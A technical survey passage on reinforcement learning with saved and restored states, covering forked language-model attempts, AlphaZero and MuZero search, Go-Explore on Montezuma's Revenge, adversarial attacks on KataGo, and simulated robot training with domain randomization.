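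The programming results fit the theory better. Targeted restarts reached the same pass rates two to three times faster than either GRPO or random restarts. The pass rates were measured on the problems the model had trained on, but with different unit tests.

In the programming experiment, Samanta and colleagues also had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, mark the first error in each failed answer. About half of the trained model's restarts began at or before that error. In those cases, at least one of the four new endings succeeded 28.7% of the time, compared with 16.3% when the restart came after the error and kept it. Restarting this way resembles the review that Karpathy said people do after solving a problem, except that the model can test its diagnosis by going back.

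### Forking a whole computer

An agent that edits files and runs programs usually works in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment. To restart an attempt from the middle, a trainer has to save the sandbox's files and running programs as well as the agent's text.

In *Branching Policy Optimization* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the agent first completes one attempt. The trainer then goes back to the points where the policy was least certain, has the agent choose again several times at each, and runs every branch to the end. The baseline for a branch is the average reward of the other branches from the same point.

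This baseline removes noise that remains when separate attempts are compared. Suppose half of all attempts reach step ten in good shape, with a 90% chance of success, and half in bad shape, with a 10% chance. The variance of the reward is 0.25 over all attempts, but 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 among branches from one state restored at step ten. The other 0.16 comes from what happened before step ten, which is irrelevant to judging the action taken there. He et al. prove that comparing branches from the same state removes exactly this part of the variance. In training, the variance of the gradient's size was roughly half of GRPO's.

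They tested the method with a seven-billion-parameter model on a simulated online shop (WebShop), household tasks described in text (ALFWorld) and real software issues (SWE-bench Verified):

| Test | GRPO | VinePPO | Branching | Time to save a state | Time for an attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 62.1% | 63.5% | 67.8% | 0.04 s | 11 s |
| ALFWorld | 60.5% | 61.2% | 66.4% | 0.14 s | 9 s |
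| SWE-bench Verified | 24.0% | 25.1% | 29.8% | 1.9 s | 182 s |

Extra attempts do not explain the difference. On WebShop, an unbranched method with about 13 attempts per task scored 62.4%, hardly more than GRPO with eight. Branching also produced fewer groups whose attempts all succeeded or all failed. On the software issues, the share of training steps with a usable signal rose from 71% to 94%.

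Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, use forks more sparingly, returning to at most four decisions in each completed attempt by a software agent. At each decision, they make the agent do something else, let it finish, and subtract the new reward from the original. The original decision gets an advantage of +1 if the original attempt passed its tests and the alternative failed, and zero if both passed or both failed. The agent trains only on the original attempt, even when the alternative did better.

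With a 14-billion-parameter model and the same number of original attempts, restarting attempts from the middle scored 41.7% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.4% for GRPO. But it used 321 GPU hours, while GRPO used 188. Li and colleagues therefore let GRPO continue until it had used as much time on the same hardware. GRPO then completed 37,824 attempts instead of 24,000, but its score rose only to 36.7%.

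The researchers tested how much of the improvement came from the forks finding better solutions to imitate. Their control made the same forks and replaced an attempt whenever a branch did better, but then applied ordinary GRPO. On a smaller budget, GRPO scored 33.3%, the control 34.4% and replay 36.2%, so more than half of the improvement came from using the branches to assign credit.

All this depends on saving, restoring and replaying with little overhead. In a test with one run per setting, doubling that overhead cut the score from 36.2% to 34.8%. Quadrupling it cut the score to 33.2%, slightly below GRPO's 33.4%.

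### Where to fork

A trainer can run only a few forks per attempt. The simplest rule is to pick the turns to fork from at random, as Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) do in *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. A fork then starts halfway through the attempt on average, so it takes about half as much compute as a full attempt.

On WebShop, He and colleagues compared several rules for choosing where to fork. Forking where the policy was most certain gave 60.8%, forking at random gave 64.5%, and forking where the policy was least certain gave 67.8%. Forking where a separately trained value network estimated the largest differences between actions did slightly better, at 68.4%. Li and colleagues also use uncertainty, but favour actions that change something, so an uncertain edit to a file ranks above an equally uncertain test run.

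But uncertainty about the next word can be misleading. A model may be uncertain only about how to phrase a step, or may write a fatal error with no uncertainty at all. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) describes a more direct signal. At each line break, the trainer appends a phrase such as "So the final answer is" and records the probabilities the model gives to possible answers. It then forks just before the line that changed those probabilities most.

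The researchers measured the true value at 128 points in one long solution and used each rule to place ten forks. The forks placed using answer probabilities covered 3.6 times as much change in value as those placed using uncertainty. Six of the uncertainty-based forks fell where success was already assured.

The benefit in training varied. In runs that differed only in where they forked, OLMo-3-7B's average mathematics score was 23.3% with the new signal and 20.7% with the best older rule. The gain for Qwen3-4B was under a point, and forking at the midpoint worked slightly better for Nemotron-9B on programming. Part of the reason may be that a trained model repeats itself, and even a perfectly placed fork provides little information when both branches do the same thing. Sibling branches from the trained Qwen model reached the same final answer 63% of the time, compared with about 5% before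 training.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment over Trees for Agentic RL*, fork where an earlier success suggests an alternative. When an attempt reaches a state that a successful attempt at the same task also passed through, and the agent is about to act differently, the trainer adds a branch that copies the successful action. If *q* is the chance of success after each action and *h* is its average under the policy, they prove that the expected gain is

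Var(*q*) / *h*

Suppose a policy chooses equally often between two actions with success rates of 80% and 20%. The average success rate *h* is then 0.5 and the variance is 0.09, so the gain is 0.09/0.5 = 0.18. Successful attempts contain the better action 80% of the time, so a policy that copies them succeeds 68% of the time instead of 50%. The formula holds only if the two states match exactly. On ALFWorld, a three-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 93.8%, compared with 77.3% for a method that forks at random, though Zhao and colleagues also added imitation and a baseline from related tasks.

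### Giving both branches the same luck

Even when the fork is well chosen, chance can obscure the comparison between branches. Li and colleagues admit only tasks whose sandboxes behave the same on repeated runs, but the agent's later choices are still random, and each branch samples them separately. An agent may choose well at the fork and then fail because of a careless edit ten steps later. So despite its name, Counterfactual Rollout Replay compares two new continuations and does not show what would have happened in the original run had the agent chosen differently.

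If *X* and *Y* are the rewards of two branches, the noise in their difference is

Var(*X* − *Y*) = Var(*X*) + Var(*Y*) − 2 Cov(*X*, *Y*)

If two outcomes each have a variance of 1 and are uncorrelated, their difference has a variance of 2. With a correlation of 0.9, the difference has a variance of 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2, and the trainer needs a tenth as many pairs for the same precision. Sharing a restored state already creates some of this correlation. In the example of attempts in good and bad shape, the outcomes of two branches from the same state have a covariance of 0.16, so the variance of their difference falls from 0.50 to 0.18.

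Reusing the same random draws after the fork can reduce variance further. Statisticians call this technique *common random numbers*, and *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) traces it to 1953. Schulman and colleagues used it for their vine branches. Ng and Jordan's *PEGASUS* (2000) fixed the draws for a whole set of scenarios in advance, which made every transition deterministic and tested every policy with the same draws.

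Suppose a second, longer route in the maze also leads to the flap but carries a 0.1-point penalty. With a fresh draw for each route, the difference between their rewards has a variance of 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48, and reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take nearly 200 pairs. If both branches share the draw, so that the flap does the same thing in each, a single pair gives the exact difference. Sharing the draw doesn't help when comparing the flap with the crumb, because the crumb's reward never varies. If one route gave a reward only when the flap opened and the other only when it stayed shut, sharing the draw would double the variance to 0.96.

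*Luck Is Not Skill* gives a condition under which pairing helps when training agents on groups of attempts, and a counterexample showing that pairing does not always reduce variance. *Same Luck, Different Choice* (2026) also applies pairing to agents. Pairing agents' branches can be difficult in practice because once the branches act differently, they may use random numbers in a different order. The tenth number might then decide a search result in one branch and a network error in the other. One solution is to tie each number to a particular event instead of to its place in the sequence.

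All of this requires control over the randomness. *Complexity of Zeroth- and First-order Stochastic Trust-Region Algorithms* (2024) notes that some systems generate randomness internally, and that a path in a quantum computation may not be repeatable.

### Learning without a fork

A learner that can't return to the middle of an attempt has to estimate how other continuations from that point would have gone, and it can use a critic to do this. *ABC* (2026) adds a second learned function that predicts the advantage of each action, and uses it with the critic to reduce the noise in an update without changing the update's average. The noise is smallest when both predictions are exactly right. But VinePPO's comparison showed how poorly an ordinary critic can judge intermediate steps.

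The learner can also keep a fading record of its recent actions, called an *eligibility trace*. When a reward arrives, each action gets credit in proportion to how much of its trace remains. If the trace fades by a tenth at every step, an action ten steps before the latest one gets about 35% as much credit. This method needs no second attempt, but it assigns credit by timing, so a useless action just before the reward gets more credit than a decisive one long before it.

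Assumptions about causes can correct some of these errors. Li and colleagues contrast their forks with earlier methods that infer the missing outcome, including baselines that use later information to separate skill from luck. Suppose the rat can see whether the flap opened, whichever way it turned. Under the coin-tossing policy, the expected reward is 0.75 when the flap opens and 0.25 when it stays shut. Relative to these values, a left turn has an advantage of +0.25 with the flap open and −0.25 with it shut, instead of +0.45 and −0.55. The average advantage is still +0.05, but the estimates are much less noisy and require no reset.

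The correction is valid only if the rat's turn has no effect on the flap. If running down the left corridor sometimes jammed the flap, the rat would blame bad luck for failures it had caused.

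## Searching from saved states in games

A program playing a board game can save the current position and try out moves and replies from it before making a single move in the actual game. It can therefore judge a move before making it, whereas a trainer who forks a language model's answer finds out how good a step was after the model has taken it. DeepMind's AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing millions of games against itself, searching from the current position before each move.

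### How AlphaZero looks ahead

AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position, gives each possible move a probability, and predicts the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. It therefore serves as both policy and critic. The search method, *Monte Carlo tree search*, grows a tree of positions from the current one by running many simulations. Each simulation has four steps:

1. *Select.* The program follows the move with the highest score, then the reply with the highest score, and so on, until it reaches a position that is not in the tree yet.
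2. *Expand.* It adds this position to the tree.
3. *Evaluate.* The network predicts the result from the new position and gives probabilities to the moves there.
4. *Back up.* The program adds the prediction to the running average of every move on the path. It switches the sign at each turn, because a good position for one player is bad for the other.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the search in words. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the selection formula for AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, which searches in a similar way:

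score = Q + *c* × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the move's running average, P is the probability the network gives it, and N is the number of simulations through it. The total is the number of simulations through all moves from the same position. The factor *c* rises slowly, from 1.25 to about 1.29 after 800 simulations.

Suppose 100 simulations have passed through a position. Move A has a probability of 60%, 80 visits and an average of 0.10, while move B has a probability of 20%, 10 visits and an average of 0.05. A scores about 0.19 and B about 0.28, so the next simulation tries B, although A has the higher average. If B's average then falls to −0.10 over ten more visits, its score drops to about 0.03 and the search returns to A. The formula sends some simulations to moves with few visits, but most to moves whose averages stay high.

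AlphaZero stops most branches early and uses its network's prediction in place of the rest of the game, whereas VinePPO ran its forks to the end of the answer. AlphaZero therefore needs a critic as well as resets. Relying on predictions makes its search very selective. In its match against Stockfish, then the leading conventional chess program, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. AlphaZero won 28 of the 100 games and lost none.

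### From the tree into the network

After 800 simulations, the share of visits that each move received is usually a better guide than the network's original probabilities. AlphaZero uses these shares both to choose its move and to train the network. Training reduces the following loss:

loss = (*z* − *v*)² − sum of π(*a*) × log *p*(*a*) + a penalty on large parameters

Here *z* is the final result of the game, *v* is the predicted result, π(*a*) is the share of visits to move *a*, and *p*(*a*) is the network's probability for it. If the network gave A 60% and B 20%, but the search made 240 visits to A and 480 to B, training moves the network's probabilities towards 30% for A and 60% for B. The next search from a similar position starts from these better probabilities and can use its simulations to look further ahead.

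AlphaZero uses a game's final result to train its value prediction for every position, much as GRPO applies a single reward to a whole answer. But it also gives its policy a separate target for each move, based on the share of search visits each option received, so it gets far more guidance from a game than the result alone could provide.

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports how well AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, played with and without search. With search, it had a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, which predicts results from differences in rating. The network alone, choosing moves without any look-ahead, had a rating of 3,055. That is professional level, close to the 3,144 of the program that beat the European champion in 2015 using search, but 2,130 points below the full AlphaGo Zero. The finished network had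 learned enough from its past searches to play well without a simulator, but not enough to make further search unnecessary.

The network must also generalise, because training can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible positions. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and reinforcement learning, puts the number of chess positions at about 10⁴⁷. AlphaZero trained on 44 million chess games. Even if each game lasted 100 moves, 800 simulations per move would total only about 3.5 × 10¹² simulations.

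### Branching inside a learned model

AlphaZero's search uses the exact rules of the game to determine which moves are legal, what position follows each one, and when the game is over. MuZero learns a substitute for the rules. One part of its network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and a possible action and predicts the next hidden state and the immediate reward. A third predicts the value of a hidden state and assigns probabilities to the actions that could be taken from it. The search runs through hidden states, and MuZero uses the real game only to find which moves are legal in the current position.

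MuZero trains its model on stretches of recorded games. It runs the model five steps ahead along the actions that were played, then corrects the predicted rewards, values and action probabilities at each step. The hidden state doesn't have to contain a picture of the board, since it is trained only to support these three predictions.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go. It set a new record across 57 Atari games, with a median score about 20 times that of human testers. In Go, the learned model stayed accurate enough to support searches a hundred times longer than those used in training. In Atari, longer searches stopped helping after about 100 simulations, which Schrittwieser and colleagues attributed to a less accurate model.

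They also tested what search contributes to learning. In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, they replaced search with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action directly from experience, while keeping the network size and amount of training the same. Without search, the system learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Even six simulations per move, fewer than the game's eight possible actions, were enough for effective learning, and more worked better.

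These branches don't require a world that can be reset, so a learner with a good enough model could compare alternatives without going back, and animals may do something similar when they imagine futures. But MuZero learned its model from many restarted games. Its record Atari scores took 20 billion frames per game, or more than ten years of continuous play. A second version, MuZero Reanalyze, used 200 million frames per game, about 38 days of play, and repeatedly searched old positions with the latest network. Its median score was about seven times the human level, versus about four times for the best earlier method with the same amount of play. Revisiting old experience can therefore replace some new experience, though 38 days is still far more than a person needs to learn an Atari game.

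### Go-Explore

Look-ahead fails when the reward is too far away to guide the search. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which an explorer collects keys and treasure in an underground maze, a player may need hundreds of precise actions between rewards. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) note in *Go-Explore* that standard Monte Carlo tree search scores no points, even with direct access to the game's simulator.

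Researchers had mostly tried giving the agent an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar places. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that such agents are prone to two problems. In *detachment*, an agent explores part of one area, moves on to another, and then forgets how to get back to the edge of the first. In *derailment*, it knows the way back but fails to follow it because it also takes random actions to discover new things. If a route needs 200 correct actions and the agent has a 1% chance of getting each one wrong, it completes the route only about 13% of the time.

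Go-Explore deals with both problems by keeping an archive. It shrinks each screen to a coarse grey image of 11 by 8 pixels and treats all screens that give the same image as one *cell*. For each cell, the archive holds a saved game and the actions that led there. The program then repeats a simple loop:

1. Choose a cell, with a preference for those that it has seldom visited or that recently led to new ones.
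2. Load the saved game, which returns the agent to that cell at once.
3. Explore from there for up to 100 actions. These are random, except that the agent repeats its previous action 95% of the time so that it keeps moving in one direction.
4. Add any new cells to the archive. If the agent reached a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score in fewer actions, replace the old entry.

This phase uses no neural network, so no policy improves and only the archive grows. Random actions are enough because the agent needs to make just a little progress from some state at the edge of what it has explored, and the archive saves that progress.

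A second phase turns the best routes into a policy. The trainer starts an agent near the end of a recorded route and trains it with PPO until it can match or beat the recorded score from that point. The trainer then moves the starting point slightly earlier and repeats the process until the agent can play from the beginning. This *backward algorithm* also needs saved states, but the agent can depart from the recorded actions. Ecoffet and colleagues found that it succeeded in 40% of attempts that used one recorded route and in all five attempts that used ten.

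The improved version in *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge, nearly four times the previous record. When the researchers defined the cells by the explorer's position, room, level and keys instead of by a shrunken image, the average rose to 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million.

Restoring states clearly helped, and two comparisons help isolate its effect. Ecoffet and colleagues used a simulated task in which a robot had to put an object on a particular shelf. They compared Go-Explore with an agent that used the same cells and got extra reward for visiting new ones. Go-Explore quickly found ways to do the task for all four shelves, while the other agent never succeeded, even with 50 times as much experience. Yin and colleagues made an even closer comparison by letting ordinary learning agents start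 some attempts from visited states whose value was uncertain. On Deep Sea, a small test of exploration, agents earned nothing when they always began at the start, but solved the task easily with this change. The same change let a fairly simple agent beat human scores on Montezuma's Revenge.

### Returning by skill

Go-Explore can also work without loading saved games. In this variant, the agent learns a policy that takes a target cell as part of its input, and uses it to play back along the best known route before exploring. Returning this way takes time, but the agent can reuse the skills it learns, so once it can get past a particular obstacle, it doesn't have to solve it again by luck. By the end of training, exploring with the policy found over four times as many cells as exploring with random actions.

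This agent averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge with cells defined by position, room, level and keys. That is far more than earlier methods scored, so Go-Explore does not depend entirely on restoring states. Restoring states with similar cells scored about eighteen times as much, although this agent's score was still rising when training ended. The agent also still restarted at the beginning of the game after each attempt. An animal that knows its way back to a distant clearing can do what this policy does, provided it survives each trip and the clearing hasn't changed.

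### Search guided by uncertainty

In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) describe a search that restores states without an archive of cells. Their algorithm, Go-With-Uncertainty, runs many copies of the game at once. Each copy mostly repeats one randomly chosen action for a short stretch. When a copy loses a life, the program replaces it with a duplicate of the highest-scoring survivor, or, if several are tied, the one in the least familiar state. If every copy dies, each returns to a random earlier point in its own history. From time to time, a whole group of copies moves to the state of its best member.

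The program measures how familiar a screen is by training one network to predict the output of another, whose parameters are random and fixed. The predictions are accurate for screens like those the program has often encountered and poor for new ones. Exploration failed when the program did not use this measure.

On Montezuma's Revenge, the exploration phase averaged 98,249 points, and the policies that the backward algorithm trained from its routes averaged 196,312. Training these policies took far more computing than finding the routes. Mhammedi and Cohan also used camera images to train a simulated hand to open a door, use a hammer and move a ball, with success rates between 95% and 100%.

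| Method | Information that defines familiar states | How it gets back | Score on Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | – | – | 4,753 |
| Best method before Go-Explore | Screen | Restarts at the beginning | 11,618 |
| Go-Explore | Shrunken screen | Loads a saved game | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore | Position, room, level, keys | Loads a saved game | 1,731,645 |
| Go-Explore with a return policy | Position, room, level, keys | Plays its way back | 97,728 |
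| Go-With-Uncertainty | Screen | Loads a saved game | 196,312 |

Such thorough searches also find flaws in the game. In 51 of the 57 runs in which the first version of Go-Explore finished level 1, its best route exploited a bug that keeps the player in a room where valuable gems continue to appear. Ecoffet and colleagues removed those routes before training the policy. Mhammedi and Cohan found another bug in the same game and had to block it.

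### A list of actions or a policy

After Go-Explore's first phase, the program has a list of actions for each cell, such as 40 steps right, a jump, then 12 steps left. It carries them out without using the screen image, which works because an Atari simulator repeats itself exactly, including any random numbers the game uses. If a skull rolled by a moment later than before, the game character would jump into it.

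An algorithm called the Brute stores every sequence of actions it has tried and the score each one earned. In a game that never varies, a single trial gives the exact result of a sequence, so the Brute repeats the best sequence found so far and occasionally changes an action to look for a better one. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* cites an earlier comparison in which the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 Atari games.

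To stop this, the paper introduced *sticky actions*. At each step, the game has a 25% chance of ignoring the agent's new action and repeating the previous one. A player who watches the screen can correct for the delay, but a memorised sequence quickly goes wrong. The chance that 20 changes of action all take effect on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

| Game | The Brute, no sticky actions | The Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no sticky actions | DQN, sticky actions |
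|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

DQN, a standard learning agent that chooses actions from the screen, scored almost the same in both versions. Varying only the start of the game does not have this effect, because everything afterwards still repeats exactly. *Dopamine* (2018), a software package for such experiments, made sticky actions its default.

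Go-Explore's final policies passed this test, since Ecoffet and colleagues trained and scored them with sticky actions. Go-Explore therefore first learns to respond to the screen in its second phase. On Montezuma's Revenge, the average score rose from 24,758 for the recorded routes to 43,791 for the policies, but on the space game Gravitar it fell from 13,385 to 7,588.

Researchers disagreed about whether Go-Explore should be allowed to explore a game without sticky actions. Ecoffet and colleagues replied that it depends on the purpose. If someone only wants the final robot to be reliable, they argued, it doesn't matter whether its training began in a simulator that never varied. But they accept that anyone studying how animals learn can't use this shortcut. Go-With-Uncertainty doesn't use it, since its games had sticky actions from the start. It also discards the actions and keeps only a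 series of saved states, so the policy is given places to reach without the steps for reaching them.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Policies learned through branching may still differ from what people learn, even when those policies respond to the current state. One way to find out is to test whether people can learn what the machine has learned, as Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) did with AlphaZero's chess in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*.

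Researchers compared lines of play that AlphaZero's search had preferred with lines it had rejected, and looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that distinguished the two. They treated each pattern as a candidate concept, and kept it only if examples of it helped another network choose better moves and human games did not already account for it. Four grandmasters then solved positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new positions of the same kinds. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

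The study had only four players and no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from practice with unusual puzzles. The selection also favoured ideas that are easy to teach. Still, the grandmasters seem to have learned from a handful of examples what AlphaZero had found through millions of games. For these ideas at least, a learner can acquire the result without exploring the branches itself, although the grandmasters already had decades of chess experience.

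Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, examined a network that plays chess at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% in the deeper ones. This suggests that the network reworks familiar concepts into something else before it chooses a move. The finding does not establish that a human expert's processing stays any closer to the concepts in chess books, because people can't read a grandmaster's brain in this way.

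### Losing to a circle of stones

The strongest evidence that these programs lack something people have comes from Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, an open-source program that learned by self-play much as AlphaZero did. The opponent won more than 97% of games against a version of KataGo playing at superhuman strength, but it was so weak at Go in general that human amateurs beat it easily.

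In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker's best trick is to let KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surround the ring. KataGo continues to rate its position as winning until just before it loses the whole ring, although a moderately experienced human would see the danger and respond. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the trick and, without help from a computer, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program.

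Lan and colleagues had found a related weakness in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022). In 58% of a set of AlphaGo Zero's games, they could make KataGo, using a short search, play a losing move by adding two stones that made no real difference to the position.

Branching during play does not seem to cause these failures, since more search reduces them. The ring attack won less often as KataGo searched further, but it still won about 72% of games when KataGo ran ten million simulations per move. Silver and colleagues argue that averaging over many positions in a tree lets the network's errors cancel out. That works when the errors differ from one position to the next. If the network overrates the ring in nearly every position that contains it, averaging preserves the error, and the search can correct it only by reaching the capture itself.

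The range of positions that arise in self-play is a more plausible cause. KataGo trains mainly against itself, so both sides share the same misjudgement. Each side rarely attacks a ring that it rates as safe, and search can't correct the network's evaluation of positions that hardly ever arise. The attacker found the weakness after training with much the same combination of self-play methods and tree search, but with a different opponent and aim. Human players learn from opponents with other styles and misconceptions, any of whom might punish a mistake that a copy of the learner would overlook.

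The missing positions don't seem to be the whole explanation, because adding them to training did not cure the problem. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: a KataGo that had trained on positions from the attack, repeated rounds in which attacker and defender trained against each other, and a Go program built around a different kind of network, a vision transformer. The defences worked against some of the old attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with other versions of the ring.

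The range of positions matters, but so does how the network generalises from them. A person who understands capture can count the empty points around a group whose shape they have never seen. KataGo has apparently learned something that gives the right answer for ordinary shapes but fails for rings, and a few thousand more examples of rings did not teach it a general rule. Nobody has trained an equally strong Go program without branching, so there is no direct test of whether such a program would fail the same way.

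The attack did depend on a reset in another way. The researchers could practise for as long as they liked against the same fixed copy of KataGo, which never learned from a defeat. A human professional who lost a large group this way would play differently in the next game.

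## Robots trained in thousands of simulated copies

A Go program can easily restart from a board position because the position is only an arrangement of stones. Nobody can restore a robot's body that way, and a fall can break it. Many robots therefore learn in a simulator, a program that calculates how a copy of the body would move. A simulated fall does no damage. The trainers then load the trained network into the real robot.

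### Four thousand bodies and one network

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal by running 4,096 simulated copies at once on one graphics processor. A single network controls every copy. Fifty times a second, it takes in the copy's speed, its joint positions and the height of the ground around it, and chooses a target position for each joint. The copy earns reward for moving at the speed and in the direction that the trainer commands, and loses a little for jerky movements and collisions. Training repeats four steps:

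1. Every copy acts for 24 steps, or about half a second.
2. The trainer adds the rewards from that half-second to the critic's prediction of what will follow, and subtracts what the critic predicted at the start. The result is roughly the advantage of what the copy did.
3. PPO updates the network using all 98,304 steps.
4. The copies carry on from where they were, now with the updated network. Any copy whose body has hit the ground, or that has walked for 20 seconds, starts again.

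The trainers stopped after 1,500 rounds, which took less than 20 minutes. Each copy had moved for 12 minutes, but together the copies had collected 34 days of experience.

The copies start on different ground with different commands, unlike the answers in a GRPO group, which branch from one state. The critic supplies the baseline, and running thousands of copies gives the network variety. Rudin and colleagues tested this by changing the number of copies while keeping the total number of steps per update the same. With fewer copies, each moving for longer, the final policy was slightly worse, which they attribute to successive moments of one walk being alike. With too many copies, each moved too briefly between updates for the results of its actions to appear, and the policy became much worse. They never used fewer than 128 copies, so the experiment doesn't show how a single robot would do.

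Restarts also let the trainer adjust the difficulty. A copy that walks off its eight-metre square of terrain starts its next attempt on a harder one, and a copy that covers less than half the commanded distance goes back a level. On stairs, the step height increases from 5 cm to 20 cm as the levels get harder.

The time limit could distort the critic's predictions. A fall ends the rewards, and the critic can learn to predict one. But a copy that reaches the 20-second limit may still be walking well, and if the trainer counted nothing after that point, the critic would learn that good walking can suddenly stop earning rewards. Rudin and colleagues therefore add the critic's prediction of what the copy would have earned had it continued, which raised the total reward by about 10–20%.

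The real ANYmal climbed and descended stairs using the same network, with its parameters fixed. The researchers had to limit the robot's speed because the map of the ground it built from laser scans was less accurate than the simulated one.

### Starting in mid-air

Trainers can also start an attempt in a state that the learner cannot yet reach. *DeepMimic* (Peng, Abbeel and colleagues, 2018) trained simulated characters to copy recorded human movements, including a backflip. If every attempt began with the character standing, it would have to learn the jump before it could practise landing, but until it could land, jumping would bring less reward than staying on its feet. *DeepMimic* instead started each attempt at a random moment in the recording, so some attempts began with the character upside down in mid-air.

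Without these starts, the character never learned to turn over in the air and made a small backwards hop instead. Its average score was only slightly lower, at 0.73 compared with 0.79 for the character that could do the flip, presumably because a hop matches much of the recording. Walking scored 0.98 with or without these starts. Most of these figures come from one training run each, though the researchers saw the same behaviour when they repeated runs.

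Ending an attempt as soon as the character fell affected the score even more. When Peng and colleagues let attempts continue after a fall, the backflip scored only 0.38. Some characters learned to fall over and mime the movement on the ground.

Local simulator access would help little here at first, because a learner that can't jump has never reached the middle of a backflip. The recording supplies that state because a person once reached it. OmniReset, the method introduced in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026), needs no recording. It trains a robot arm on tasks such as screwing a leg into a table. Before training, a program generates four kinds of starting state: the gripper away from the object, next to it, holding it in the air, or touching it when it is almost in place. To produce the last kind, the program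 puts the object in its final position and dislodges it with small random forces.

Attempts that start near the goal soon succeed, and the critic then learns to value the states that lead there. The policy gets no instructions about the order in which to go through them. To put a drawer into a cabinet, the arm learned to flip the drawer over and push it in, without ever holding it firmly. With ordinary starting states, adding more simulated copies soon stops helping because they all revisit the same few situations, but OmniReset kept improving as copies were added. A version that uses camera images worked on a real arm without further training and tried again after mistakes, though the paper's summary describes its success rates only as "non-trivial".

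### Making the copies differ

A simulator never matches the real world exactly, and a policy can learn to exploit the differences. In early experiments for *The Open Ant* (2026), a paper about a small research robot, a simulated policy earned high rewards by rapidly jittering the robot's feet, a movement the real robot could not reproduce.

The usual remedy is *domain randomization*, which varies friction, mass, motor strength and delays across the copies, so that a trick that depends on one exact value fails in most of them. In the ANYmal experiment, friction varied between 0.5 and 1.25, and the simulator pushed every robot once every ten seconds. If the ranges are wide enough, real-world conditions should fall within them.

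OpenAI took this furthest with a human-like robot hand, in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019). Ordinary software worked out the moves, and a policy had to learn to carry them out with the hand without dropping the cube. Training started with a single set of physical values, measured from the real hand. The system periodically set one value, such as gravity, to the edge of its current range. The range grew if the policy did well there and shrank if it did badly. By the end, gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, and the width of the cube from 4.9 to 6.6 cm.

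They measured the benefit on an easier task, in which the hand turns a block to one requested position after another, up to 50 times:

| How the ranges were set | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| By hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatically, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatically, much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two policies perform about equally well in simulation, but the second is five times better on the real hand. The comparison is slightly unfair to the first, because the researchers had not retuned its ranges after changing the hardware. An earlier policy with hand-tuned ranges scored 18.8.

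For the cube, training continued for months and used about 13,000 years of simulated experience. In ten trials, the best policy twice completed a sequence equivalent to solving a fully scrambled cube, and it completed at least half of the sequence six times. Sensors inside the cube measured how its faces had turned. When the hand relied on cameras for this too, it never completed the full sequence.

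### Recognising a world from half a second

A policy that has to work on both ice and rubber tends to be overcautious if it can't detect which one the robot is standing on, and does better if it can. In *RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation), Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) trained a small four-legged robot, the Unitree A1, in two stages to detect such differences.

In the first stage, the policy receives the true conditions from the simulator: the load and its position, the strength of each motor, the friction, and the height of the ground. A network compresses these 17 numbers into eight, and the policy learns to walk with the eight numbers as part of its input. In the second stage, another network learns to estimate the eight numbers from the last half-second of sensations and actions. For example, if a leg pushes back and moves further than expected, the ground is probably slippery. The right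 answer is available in simulation, so the trainer can correct every estimate. On the real robot, where nobody knows the true numbers, the policy uses the estimates instead.

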